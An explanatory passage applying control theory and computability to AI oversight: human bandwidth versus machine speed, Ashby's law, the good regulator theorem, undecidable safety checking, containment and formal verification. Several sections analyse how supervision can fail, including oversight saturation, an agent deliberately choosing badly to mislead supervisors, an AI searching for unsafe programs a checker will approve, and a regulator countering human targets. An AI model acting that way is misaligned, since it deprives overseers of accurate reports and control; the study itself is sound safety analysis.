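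When several variables share a channel, control can depend on which variable's bits get priority. Sahai and Mitter give an example with two variables that grow by factors of about 1.27 and 1.04 per step, which together need 0.39 bits per step. The channel loses 40 per cent of the bits sent, so its capacity is 0.6 bits per step. If all bits get equal priority, the channel can carry only 0.38 bits per step reliably enough to keep the mean of |x|³ bounded, which is too few. Sending the faster-growing variable's bits first solves the problem.

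### Can slow people control fast machines?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist produces about ten characters a second, and English text contains roughly one bit per character because it is predictable. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second. The other tasks in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, while the senses receive about a billion bits per second.

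Zheng and Meister expect machines to operate at thousands of bits per second, and they advise people to stay out of the machines' way. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents in companies, argues from the mismatch between people and machines that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". According to the paper, the overseer's variety must at least match the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating. But human variety is fixed, while the agents' variety multiplies with their number, tools and autonomy.

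The theorems don't support this conclusion unless the amount of behaviour that needs regulating grows with the agents' total output. A computer that prints a million random digits a second produces over three million bits per second, but a supervisor who only wants to keep it from overheating can ignore all of them. The minimum rate in the data-rate theorem depends only on the diverging variables that the supervisor wants to stabilise.

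The comparison also measures people and machines differently. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the human figure of 10 bits per second counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. For example, Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key. A fair comparison would leave out the same kind of detail from the machine's output. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the human figure, arguing that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement.

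Even a very unstable machine, such as the X-29 aircraft, may need little information to control. Controlling a deviation that grows at a rate of p per second takes p/ln 2 bits per second. For the X-29, with p = 6, that is about 8.7 bits per second, which is within the range humans can process. The pilot's reaction time makes the X-29 so hard to fly by hand, just as it makes a short stick hard to balance.

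A supervisor can also leave the fast variables to an automatic controller and watch only the slow ones. *The CASE Framework* itself recommends tools that amplify human oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't need to review every action if automated checks and limited permissions keep consequential activity within bounds they can assess. A working off switch requires even less information, because it brings the machine to the same state from almost any other. The supervisor only has to decide whether to press it.

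### Where the worry survives

A controller can still run short of information if many processes diverge independently. Suppose a person supervises 600 processes, and each doubles its deviation every minute. Together they produce uncertainty at 10 bits per second, which would use all of the person's estimated capacity even if every bit went to the right process. If the processes move together, one measurement may cover them all, so the information needed doesn't depend only on the number of processes.

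In practice, reviewers may gather much less than 10 bits per second. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too readily, and repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. A reviewer who approves 99 per cent of requests conveys at most 0.08 bits per decision. That can be enough if one request in a hundred is harmful and the reviewer catches it. But if the decisions don't depend on what the agents are doing, they contain no information about it, and the supervision is open loop.

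A supervisor with plenty of information can still fail by responding too late. If a deviation doubles every second, it grows about a thousandfold before a supervisor who takes ten seconds can respond. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about heating systems, which must produce enough heat and respond about as quickly as the weather changes.

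The data-rate theorem also assumes that the sensor observes the diverging variables and that the sensor's designer knows which ones to report. For AI agents, the diverging variables may be hard to identify in advance. If nothing in the reports depends on a diverging variable, reading them faster won't help the supervisor control it.

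## Must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

A controller that knows exactly what has gone wrong can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, turned this idea into a theorem, the law of requisite variety. The theorem is too narrow to prove that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls, though people often cite it as proof.

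### Ashby's law

Ashby describes regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose a disturbance pushes a machine between 1 and 8 units off target, and the controller can leave the machine alone or move it back 4 units.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position if left alone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
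| Position if moved back by 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Position with the better response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The better responses leave four possible outcomes. No strategy leaves fewer, because one of the two responses must be used for at least four of the eight disturbances, and it leads to a different position each time.

In general, suppose that no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. With D disturbances and R responses, there are then at least D/R different outcomes. Measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In the table, that is 3 bits minus 1 bit, or 2 bits. The controller would need at least eight responses to hold the machine at a single position. The bound is the same whether the disturbances arise by chance or an opponent chooses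 them, as long as the controller sees each one before responding.

Enough variety does not guarantee success. If the correction were 8 units instead of 4, the two responses would never lead to the same position, and every strategy would leave eight outcomes. The law also covers only the number of outcomes, not whether they are good.

The running example meets Ashby's condition because, for any fixed input, different disturbances lead to different states. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is the information-theoretic version of the same idea, with bits of measurement in place of the number of responses.

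### Systems that absorb disturbances

Many systems don't meet the condition. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who must parry each thrust differently, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing.

If a single response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls from D/R to D/(kR). Suppose the machine in the table settles into slots two units wide, so that positions 1 and 2 become one outcome, 3 and 4 become another, and so on. Then k is 2, and two responses can reduce the eight disturbances to two outcomes. In logarithms, dividing by k means subtracting a further term, log k, which *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, calls buffering. At the extreme, if a reset button returns the machine to zero from any position, no other response is needed.

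Ashby points out that no invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. It therefore applies to a real system only after someone has worked out the table, including which disturbances matter and which outcomes count as different.

### Disturbances and total complexity

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says the law requires a controller to have at least as many distinguishable states as its environment. It concludes that an AI agent's internal representations and its outputs must each match the variety of the world it works in. This version leaves out Ashby's condition and counts all the states of the environment, instead of only the disturbances that would change the outcome.

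In his chapter on very large systems, Ashby warns that size alone does not make a system hard to control. Large systems are often harder to control because they have more parts that may start in an unknown condition and more places where outside influences can enter, but these matter only if they affect the variables that someone wants to regulate.

A thermostat with one switch doesn't need to respond to turbulence in a room, because turbulence hardly affects the average temperature. It does have to respond to changes in how fast the room loses heat. Suppose this rate has 11 possible levels, from 0 to 2 kilowatts in steps of 0.2, and the heater supplies 2 kilowatts when it is on. If the thermostat could switch the heater only once every ten minutes, the room's net gain or loss of heat over each ten-minute period could still take at least six different values. If it can switch every minute,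 it can run the heater for anywhere from zero to ten minutes in each period, which gives it 11 responses, one for each rate of loss. But if the owner wanted exactly 20 degrees in every corner, the turbulence would matter and one switch would not be enough.

A rider could never direct a horse muscle by muscle, but can control the stronger animal with a few signals because it keeps its own balance and chooses where to put its feet. Roots and loose stones therefore rarely affect its speed or direction. This works only while the horse cooperates. If it bolts, its own behaviour becomes a disturbance, and the rider needs a response that works on a frightened horse. Comparing the complexity of horse and rider won't show whether the rider has such a response.

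An environmental agency can enforce a limit on what a chemical company discharges into a river without following the company's millions of internal decisions. A financial regulator with ten remedies for 1,000 kinds of harm to customers has a harder job. If each remedy gives a different result for every kind of harm, the regulator can't reduce the number of possible results below 100. Suspending a firm's licence might stop all 1,000 harms, but it would also stop the firm's useful business. And if the firm invents a new kind of harm, the regulator's plan for which remedy to use against each harm won't cover it.

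### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a controller needs. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

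The theorem concerns a system whose state S varies with fixed probabilities, a regulator that chooses an action R, and an outcome Z that depends only on S and R. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be more concentrated and their entropy would be lower, which is impossible because the regulator is already optimal. All the actions it takes in that state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator can use just one of them.

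Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because each state of the system corresponds to an action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that by this definition a regulator that takes the same action in every state would also count as a model. The rule u = −2x, which is a single multiplication, would count too.

The theorem doesn't cover regulators that are good but not optimal. In the running example, a gain of 1.5 stabilises systems with any growth factor between 0.5 and 2.5, so an engineer could not tell from the controller which of these systems it was built for. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

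Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly, but a real regulator must often infer it from partial evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes another restriction by allowing the outcome to be partly random. Removing these restrictions still does not make a function of the state a model in the usual sense.

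### A model of the disturbance

Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. It concerns controllers that detect disturbances only through the errors those disturbances cause.

The better such controllers hold the outcome constant, the less information about the disturbance reaches them. Conant and Ashby therefore consider it better to sense the disturbance directly. In their example, a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. Nerves in the skin detect cold air sooner, so the body can start producing more heat before the blood cools.

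A controller that measures only the error can still reach zero error if the disturbance follows a pattern. In the running example, holding x at zero requires the input to equal −w(t) at every step. But once x is zero, the controller receives no further information, so it must produce the pattern of w by itself, using an internal copy of the rule that generates it.

For a constant wind, the copy is the running total z in the integral controller, which stays at a fixed value when the error is zero. If the wind strengthens by 0.01 at every step, that controller leaves a permanent error of 0.1, because z keeps growing at the required rate only if the error is not zero. A second running total, which adds up the values of the first, removes this error. The rule

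u(t) = −1.5x(t) − 0.1z(t) − 0.005q(t), with q(t+1) = q(t) + z(t)

keeps the loop stable. For a wind that rises and falls every 12 steps, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period.

As long as the loop remains stable, the controller needs an exact model of the disturbance but not of the system it controls. This doesn't extend to irregular disturbances, which follow no rule that the controller could copy.

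### When a controller must have a broader model

Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem shows when a controller must store beliefs about the system. The controller first receives some evidence about the system's state, saves a summary of it, and then receives further information that determines its task. Wentworth proves that the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states, given four conditions:

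- The controller makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the controller must remember the earlier part.
- The controller stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities, at least one task calls for different actions.

For example, suppose a controller reads a barometer in the morning and must decide in the afternoon whether to bet on rain. If the odds are always even, it only has to remember whether rain is more likely than not. It has to remember the probability itself if the odds may vary, because readings that imply a 60 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of rain call for different decisions when the bet breaks even at 65 per cent. It can still forget the difference between two readings that both imply 60 per cent.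 Without the third condition, it could store the raw reading and never work out a probability in advance.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers every successful regulator, including those that are not optimal. It treats the controller and environment as deterministic, and calls the controller a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the controller, an observer can list the environment's states that may occur with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can always treat these lists as the controller's beliefs, because they change consistently as new readings arrive.

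Such beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer would attribute the same belief to it at all times. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. They also stress that an observer chooses how to interpret the controller and that other interpretations may be possible.

The term "world model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues define it more strictly, as an approximation of the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. They prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently general agent chooses its actions can work out these probabilities.

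The method gives the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding. Suppose an action opens a door with unknown probability. The agent can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most 30 times in 100 tries, or press a blue button and succeed if it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent's choice shows roughly whether the probability is above or below 30 per cent, and repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

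The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and fixed probabilities. The agent must be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

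For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, and a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if n is 101 and at most 0.01 if n is 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must encode accurate information about its environment if it can pursue very long goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error can be about six times as large as P.

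Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered accurate models of the environment on average, and the models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that agents need no such model if all their goals concern only the next step. They construct an agent that is optimal for those goals whatever the probability of a given transition, so nobody can infer that probability from its choices. Together with Wentworth's theorem, this suggests that whether an agent needs a model depends on its range of tasks. A thermostat has only one task and needs no model, but an assistant needs one if it has to pursue many goals that take many steps.

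*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to some less general agents. Richens and colleagues hope supervisors could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. Their theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The method also works only if the agent tries to achieve the test goals, so an agent that chose badly on purpose could mislead the supervisor.

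### Reducing the variety a controller faces

When a controller has too few responses, its designers can sometimes change the problem instead of building a more complex controller.

**Coarser goals.** In the table of eight disturbances, two responses are enough if every position from 1 to 4 is acceptable. Ashby calls lowering the standard a "somewhat trivial" solution, but a thermostat uses it whenever it lets the temperature drift within a range. The controller then no longer corrects differences within the acceptable range, so the designer must be sure they are harmless.

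**Restricting the system.** A speed limiter on a lorry rules out some dangerous situations before the driver has to deal with them. Imposing a restriction usually also rules out some useful behaviour. Sometimes the system is already more restricted than it looks. Ten influences that can each take two values appear to have 1,024 combinations, but if they always change together there are only two. According to Ashby, finding such constraints is the only hope for a controller that cannot gain capacity or accept a lower standard.

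**Standard interfaces.** Ashby considers a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. The inputs have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ combinations, far too many to try. But if each input affects only its own part of the machine, and an engineer can test the parts separately, 1,250 trials are enough. Standard interfaces make this possible by limiting how the parts can affect one another. If the parts interact in a way the engineer has missed, 1,250 trials may no longer be enough.

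**Aggregation.** Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 10 per cent chance of using water at a given moment. If they act independently, the number using water is almost always between 900 and 1,100. The water company can respond to that total without knowing which households make it up. The range no longer holds if they all turn on their taps during the same break in a football match. An average can also hide a local problem. For example, a building's mean temperature can be normal while one of its pipes is frozen.

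### Adding variety with machines

Ashby argues that because one person's capacity is limited, the law of requisite variety implies that Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". But his last chapter describes how a person can regulate more by building or choosing a machine to do it.

Suppose the owner of a water bath has to decide 100 times a day whether to warm it or cool it, which adds up to 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of design choices, those choices replace about 36 times as many bits of decisions in that year. This works because the same kinds of disturbance recur, so the owner can choose the response to each kind once.

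In another of Ashby's examples, 20 people can't keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity by hand, but they can maintain air-conditioners that do. The law still holds, because the extra variety comes from outside the 20 people. The air-conditioners' designers supplied some of it, and each machine gets the rest by measuring its own room. Ashby compares this to a crane, whose driver lifts heavy loads with energy from another source.

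The people still have to notice when a machine breaks down and deal with disturbances its designers did not foresee. If one air-conditioner in a hundred needs attention on a given day, the 20 mechanics have 20 repairs to make. If a shared design fault stops all 2,000 at once, they have to control the rooms by hand again.

In the same chapter, Ashby asks whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with society's problems. Earlier in the book, he shows that a person who sets the target for a perfect regulator completely controls the outcome. The regulator needs enough variety to counter all the disturbances, but the person only has to choose among the possible targets. With three targets, each choice takes at most 1.58 bits, even if the regulator faces a million different disturbances. Ashby assumes here that the regulator obeys. A regulator with its own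 target could use the same variety to counter the person's attempts to change the outcome.

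## What no general safety checker can decide

Before switching on a powerful regulator, its owner might want to check its program for dangerous behaviour. Long programs take too long to check by hand, so the owner could use a second program to check the first. Mathematicians have proved that no such checker can be right about every program. Whether this is a problem for controlling AI depends on whether anyone needs a checker that works on every program.

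### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses the checker to predict whether p stops when given its own text as input. If the prediction is that p stops, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about G, so it can't exist. Problems that no algorithm can solve in every case are called undecidable.

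Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that does nothing but loop forever lacks the property (if it has it, use the opposite property), and let S be a program that has it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input x, we can write a new program that first simulates M on x and then does whatever S does. The new program has the property if M stops. Otherwise it never gets past the simulation, so it lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

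Running a program in a simulation can't always replace a safety checker. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. If the program is dangerous, a long enough simulation will reveal it, but no simulation can show that it is harmless. For some rules, such as that every customer must eventually get an answer, a simulation can't confirm a violation either, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

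### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply these results to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Their argument, which appeared in a journal in 2021, has five premises:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and it can act on the results.
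2. R can carry out any computation that a computer can, and D can contain any program and its input.
3. The machine's language includes at least one operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. To contain the machine is to stop R whenever it would harm people and to let it run otherwise.
5. This requires a checker that always reaches a correct answer, for every R and D, about whether harm will follow.

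They then describe a program that simulates an arbitrary program T on an input I and afterwards carries out the harmful operation. This new program harms people if and only if T halts on I. The checker in the fifth premise would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. They conclude that containment is impossible.

The proof is correct for a checker that must handle every program, but it establishes much less about any particular machine. The second premise means that the machine could run any program, but its harmful actions need not depend on the outcome of those programs. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory. If it runs them in a simulation with no link to the outside world, nobody has to predict which of them will stop. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also infers too much from the theorems of Gödel and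 Turing in concluding that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable, because a machine that can run unpredictable programs need not run any.

People can also settle individual cases of an undecidable problem. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is with about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states. Experts believed these programs would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a machine-checked proof.

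### Undecidable questions about linear systems

Undecidability also arises in control problems that look much simpler than AI. For example, a system with two variables might switch between two linear laws in any order. Law A sets the next x₁ to 2x₂ and the next x₂ to zero. Law B sets the next x₁ to zero and the next x₂ to 2x₁. Either law alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the laws alternate, starting with A, the state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and its size keeps doubling.

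The dangerous order is easy to find here, but not in general. In *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) report their proof that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of linear laws, whether the state stays bounded under every order of switching.

This is possible because a sequence of linear laws can carry out a computation. If one variable holds a number n and another always equals 1, a linear law can change n to 10n + 3, which adds the digit 3 to the end of n. Different laws can add different digits, so a sequence of them can write any text, and some questions about texts are undecidable. One is Post's correspondence problem, which is to determine, for a given list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of pairs spells the same text with its first words as with its second words. For the list (a, ab) and (bb, b), the answer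 is yes, because the first pair followed by the second spells "abb" both ways. No algorithm can answer the question for every list, even if the lists have only seven pairs. The proof about bounded states relies on a related problem about machines that move at random, according to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024).

The difficulty remains when the state itself determines which law applies. Blondel and Tsitsiklis give the example of a system that follows one linear law on one side of a boundary and a different one on the other. Such systems can arise when a controller, like a thermostat, can only switch something on or off.

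Engineers can still check the stability of most switching systems. Algorithms can calculate the worst long-run growth factor, over all orders of switching, as accurately as desired. If the factor is 0.9 or 1.1, a good enough approximation shows whether the system is stable. The calculation may go on forever only if the factor is exactly 1. According to *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015), nobody knew then whether some other algorithm could always tell if the factor is below 1.

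An engineer can avoid the problem by requiring a margin. Suppose a checker calculates the factor to within 0.005 and accepts a system only if the result is at most 0.99. This checker always finishes and never accepts an unstable system. It refuses some stable systems with factors between 0.985 and 1, but most engineers would not want to rely on those. But the calculation can be very slow for large systems, so *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026) looks for stability proofs, similar to Lyapunov functions, that take less computation.

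### Refusing what the checker cannot verify

The same approach works for programs. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes, as its fourth premise, that the checker must let every harmless program run, so it doesn't apply to a checker that may refuse some of them. A checker that refuses every program is safe, and a more useful one accepts only programs that come with a proof of safety that the checker can verify in a limited time. The Linux operating system already checks small programs that users want to run inside its core, and refuses any that it can't show will finish and use memory safely.

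Pérez-Acle proves that if a safety checker's rulebook takes up n bits and never approves a dangerous program, it fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. A checkable list is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. Harmless programs that nobody needs can be left off.

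How often a checker fails in practice depends on who writes the programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that hard cases are rare and come mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but not about an AI searching for an unsafe program that the checker will approve. A sound checker never approves an unsafe program, but one that relies on tests or rules of thumb may approve many.

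### Designing a system together with its proof

The fifth premise requires a single checker that works on every program, but a developer may need to verify only one program. Developers who write a program and its proof together don't have to find a proof for an arbitrary program.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs may do. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

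These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, but attackers have shown that it may not. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which lets a program change data it has no permission to touch. The kernel's proof remains correct, but it doesn't cover a computer whose memory behaves this way.

### Finite memory and machines built to halt

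Turing's theorem is about computers with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives no new input, it must either stop within 2^M steps or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could therefore decide whether the machine stops by running it for 2^M steps.

This makes the problem decidable but not practical to solve. For a machine with only 300 bits of memory, 2^M is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A time limit helps more, because a checker can simulate a program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must, for some programs, take about as long as the program itself. If the inputs are not known in advance, the checker may also have to repeat the simulation for each possible input. There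 are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI from parts that developers have already proved safe. They also describe a filter that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Like the safety filters in control theory, this one has to judge only the current output. But it depends on a judge that recognizes harmful outputs, which Melo and colleagues assume someone has already written.

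The filter also needs an output to check, so Melo and colleagues require the AI to stop after a limited number of steps. Developers already limit language models this way, but an AI agent may call the model in an endless loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. They also suggest reducing the agent's reward the longer it runs, until continuing is not worthwhile. The counter is safer, because the penalty works only if the agent pursues the reward its developers specified, and whether it does is one of the things to be verified.

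Halting doesn't make an AI safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The AI could do great harm before it stops. The time limit does make the question of safety decidable, and a short enough limit may make it practical to answer.

### What verification may cost

Each of these solutions restricts the system, and people may not want the restricted version. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification works for tasks such as scheduling trains, but they expect people to use superintelligent machines for epidemics, poverty and climate change. Those problems require powerful sensors and inputs as complex as the world, which they think makes the machines impossible to verify. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider quotes a similar remark by Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it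 is safe".

Unexpected behaviour can still be verified in some cases. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but it is easy to prove that it will make only legal moves. Verification is possible if the safety rule doesn't depend on the part of the behaviour that people can't predict. Such a rule is much harder to find for a system that advises governments on epidemics.

If an AI can rewrite its own program, a proof that its current version is safe may not apply to the next version, even if both always halt. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether its next change will preserve safety, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

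But developers can demand a new proof for each change and keep the old version until they get one. The AI can still change, but only in ways that someone can prove safe. This gives up some generality, and the theorem doesn't show how much. Haider describes another obstacle. An AI can't in general prove that its own reasoning is sound, so it may be unable to approve a successor that reasons the same way. An independent proof checker avoids this problem because it checks each proof without relying on the AI that wrote it, though people then have to trust the checker.

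Competition could make even a moderate cost matter. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from software to AI systems that act in the physical world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification describes which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

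In the running example, the world model is the equation with w at most 0.5 in size, the specification is that x must stay between −1 and 1, and the verifier checks the Lyapunov proof that u = −1.5x keeps it there. For an AI, the verifier could check each proposed action before it takes effect, so nobody would have to understand how the AI chose it.

Because no one can predict exactly what a person will do, the proposal lets the world model list a range of possible behaviours. The verifier can then require a worst-case guarantee, meaning that the system is safe under all of them. Developers can also limit how long each approval lasts and switch to a simpler backup system when observations contradict the model.

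Writing the specification may be harder than proving that a system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition, and that a simple substitute measure may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable AI optimises for that measure. They suggest starting with narrower goals, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens, or building AI hardware with a remote off switch.

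### Proofs and the models they rely on

Critics with engineering experience doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the most serious threats. Formal verification helped NASA eliminate errors in the design of the computer that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier might need a model of how it affects the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A model also needs real-world data to start from, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect proof about a machine's design, someone would have to inspect the machine to check that it matches the design.

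These objections are strongest against proofs that an AI will never cause harm, and weaker against narrow guarantees. For example, a synthesiser can reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens without a model of the human body, although it might still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But causing harm takes less knowledge than ruling it out. A burglar needs only one unlocked window, while the owner has to check them all. The AI's understanding may also be in a form that people can't inspect. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes training agents to learn models that a verifier can analyse, with measurable errors.

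Writing the proofs, at least, has become much easier. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, about 85 times the length of the original seL4 proof, and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines, so people can trust the result by examining the checker and the exact statement it checked, without reading the whole proof.

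Proofs that once took too many years of expert work may therefore become practical for much larger programs than seL4. But a physical system, unlike the objects in a mathematical theorem, can't be defined exactly, so a proof about it is only as good as the model it uses. If the real growth factor in the running example is 2.6 instead of 2, the proof that x stays between −1 and 1 is still valid for the model. But in the real system, the rule u = −1.5x leaves a factor of 1.1, so the deviation can grow without limit.

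Small errors in a model add up, like small risks from noise. If the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, even a perfect proof gives a guarantee of only about 90 per cent over 100 steps under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. A low average error is not enough either, because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out, model errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system learns from the results.

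Proofs that take less work can help with this by covering many possible models at once. If the specification allows deviations of up to 5, a single proof shows that u = −1.5x is safe for every growth factor from 0.6 to 2.4. Someone still has to measure whether the real system's growth factor is in that range.

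## Language models and AI agents as controlled systems

Before engineers can apply any of these theorems to an AI system, they have to decide what its state, inputs, outputs and disturbances are. For a language model, these choices depend on whether they are training it, talking to it or supervising its actions.

A language model takes a text as input and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training. The model calculates the probabilities in a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that its output can trigger actions.

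### Three levels of control

| | Training | Conversation | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The weights | The text so far and its activations | The text so far, plus the files, accounts and machines the agent can affect |
| Input | Training examples and rewards | Prompts, or direct changes to activations | Instructions, permissions, blocks and stop commands |
| Output | Scores on tests | Generated text | Actions and reports |
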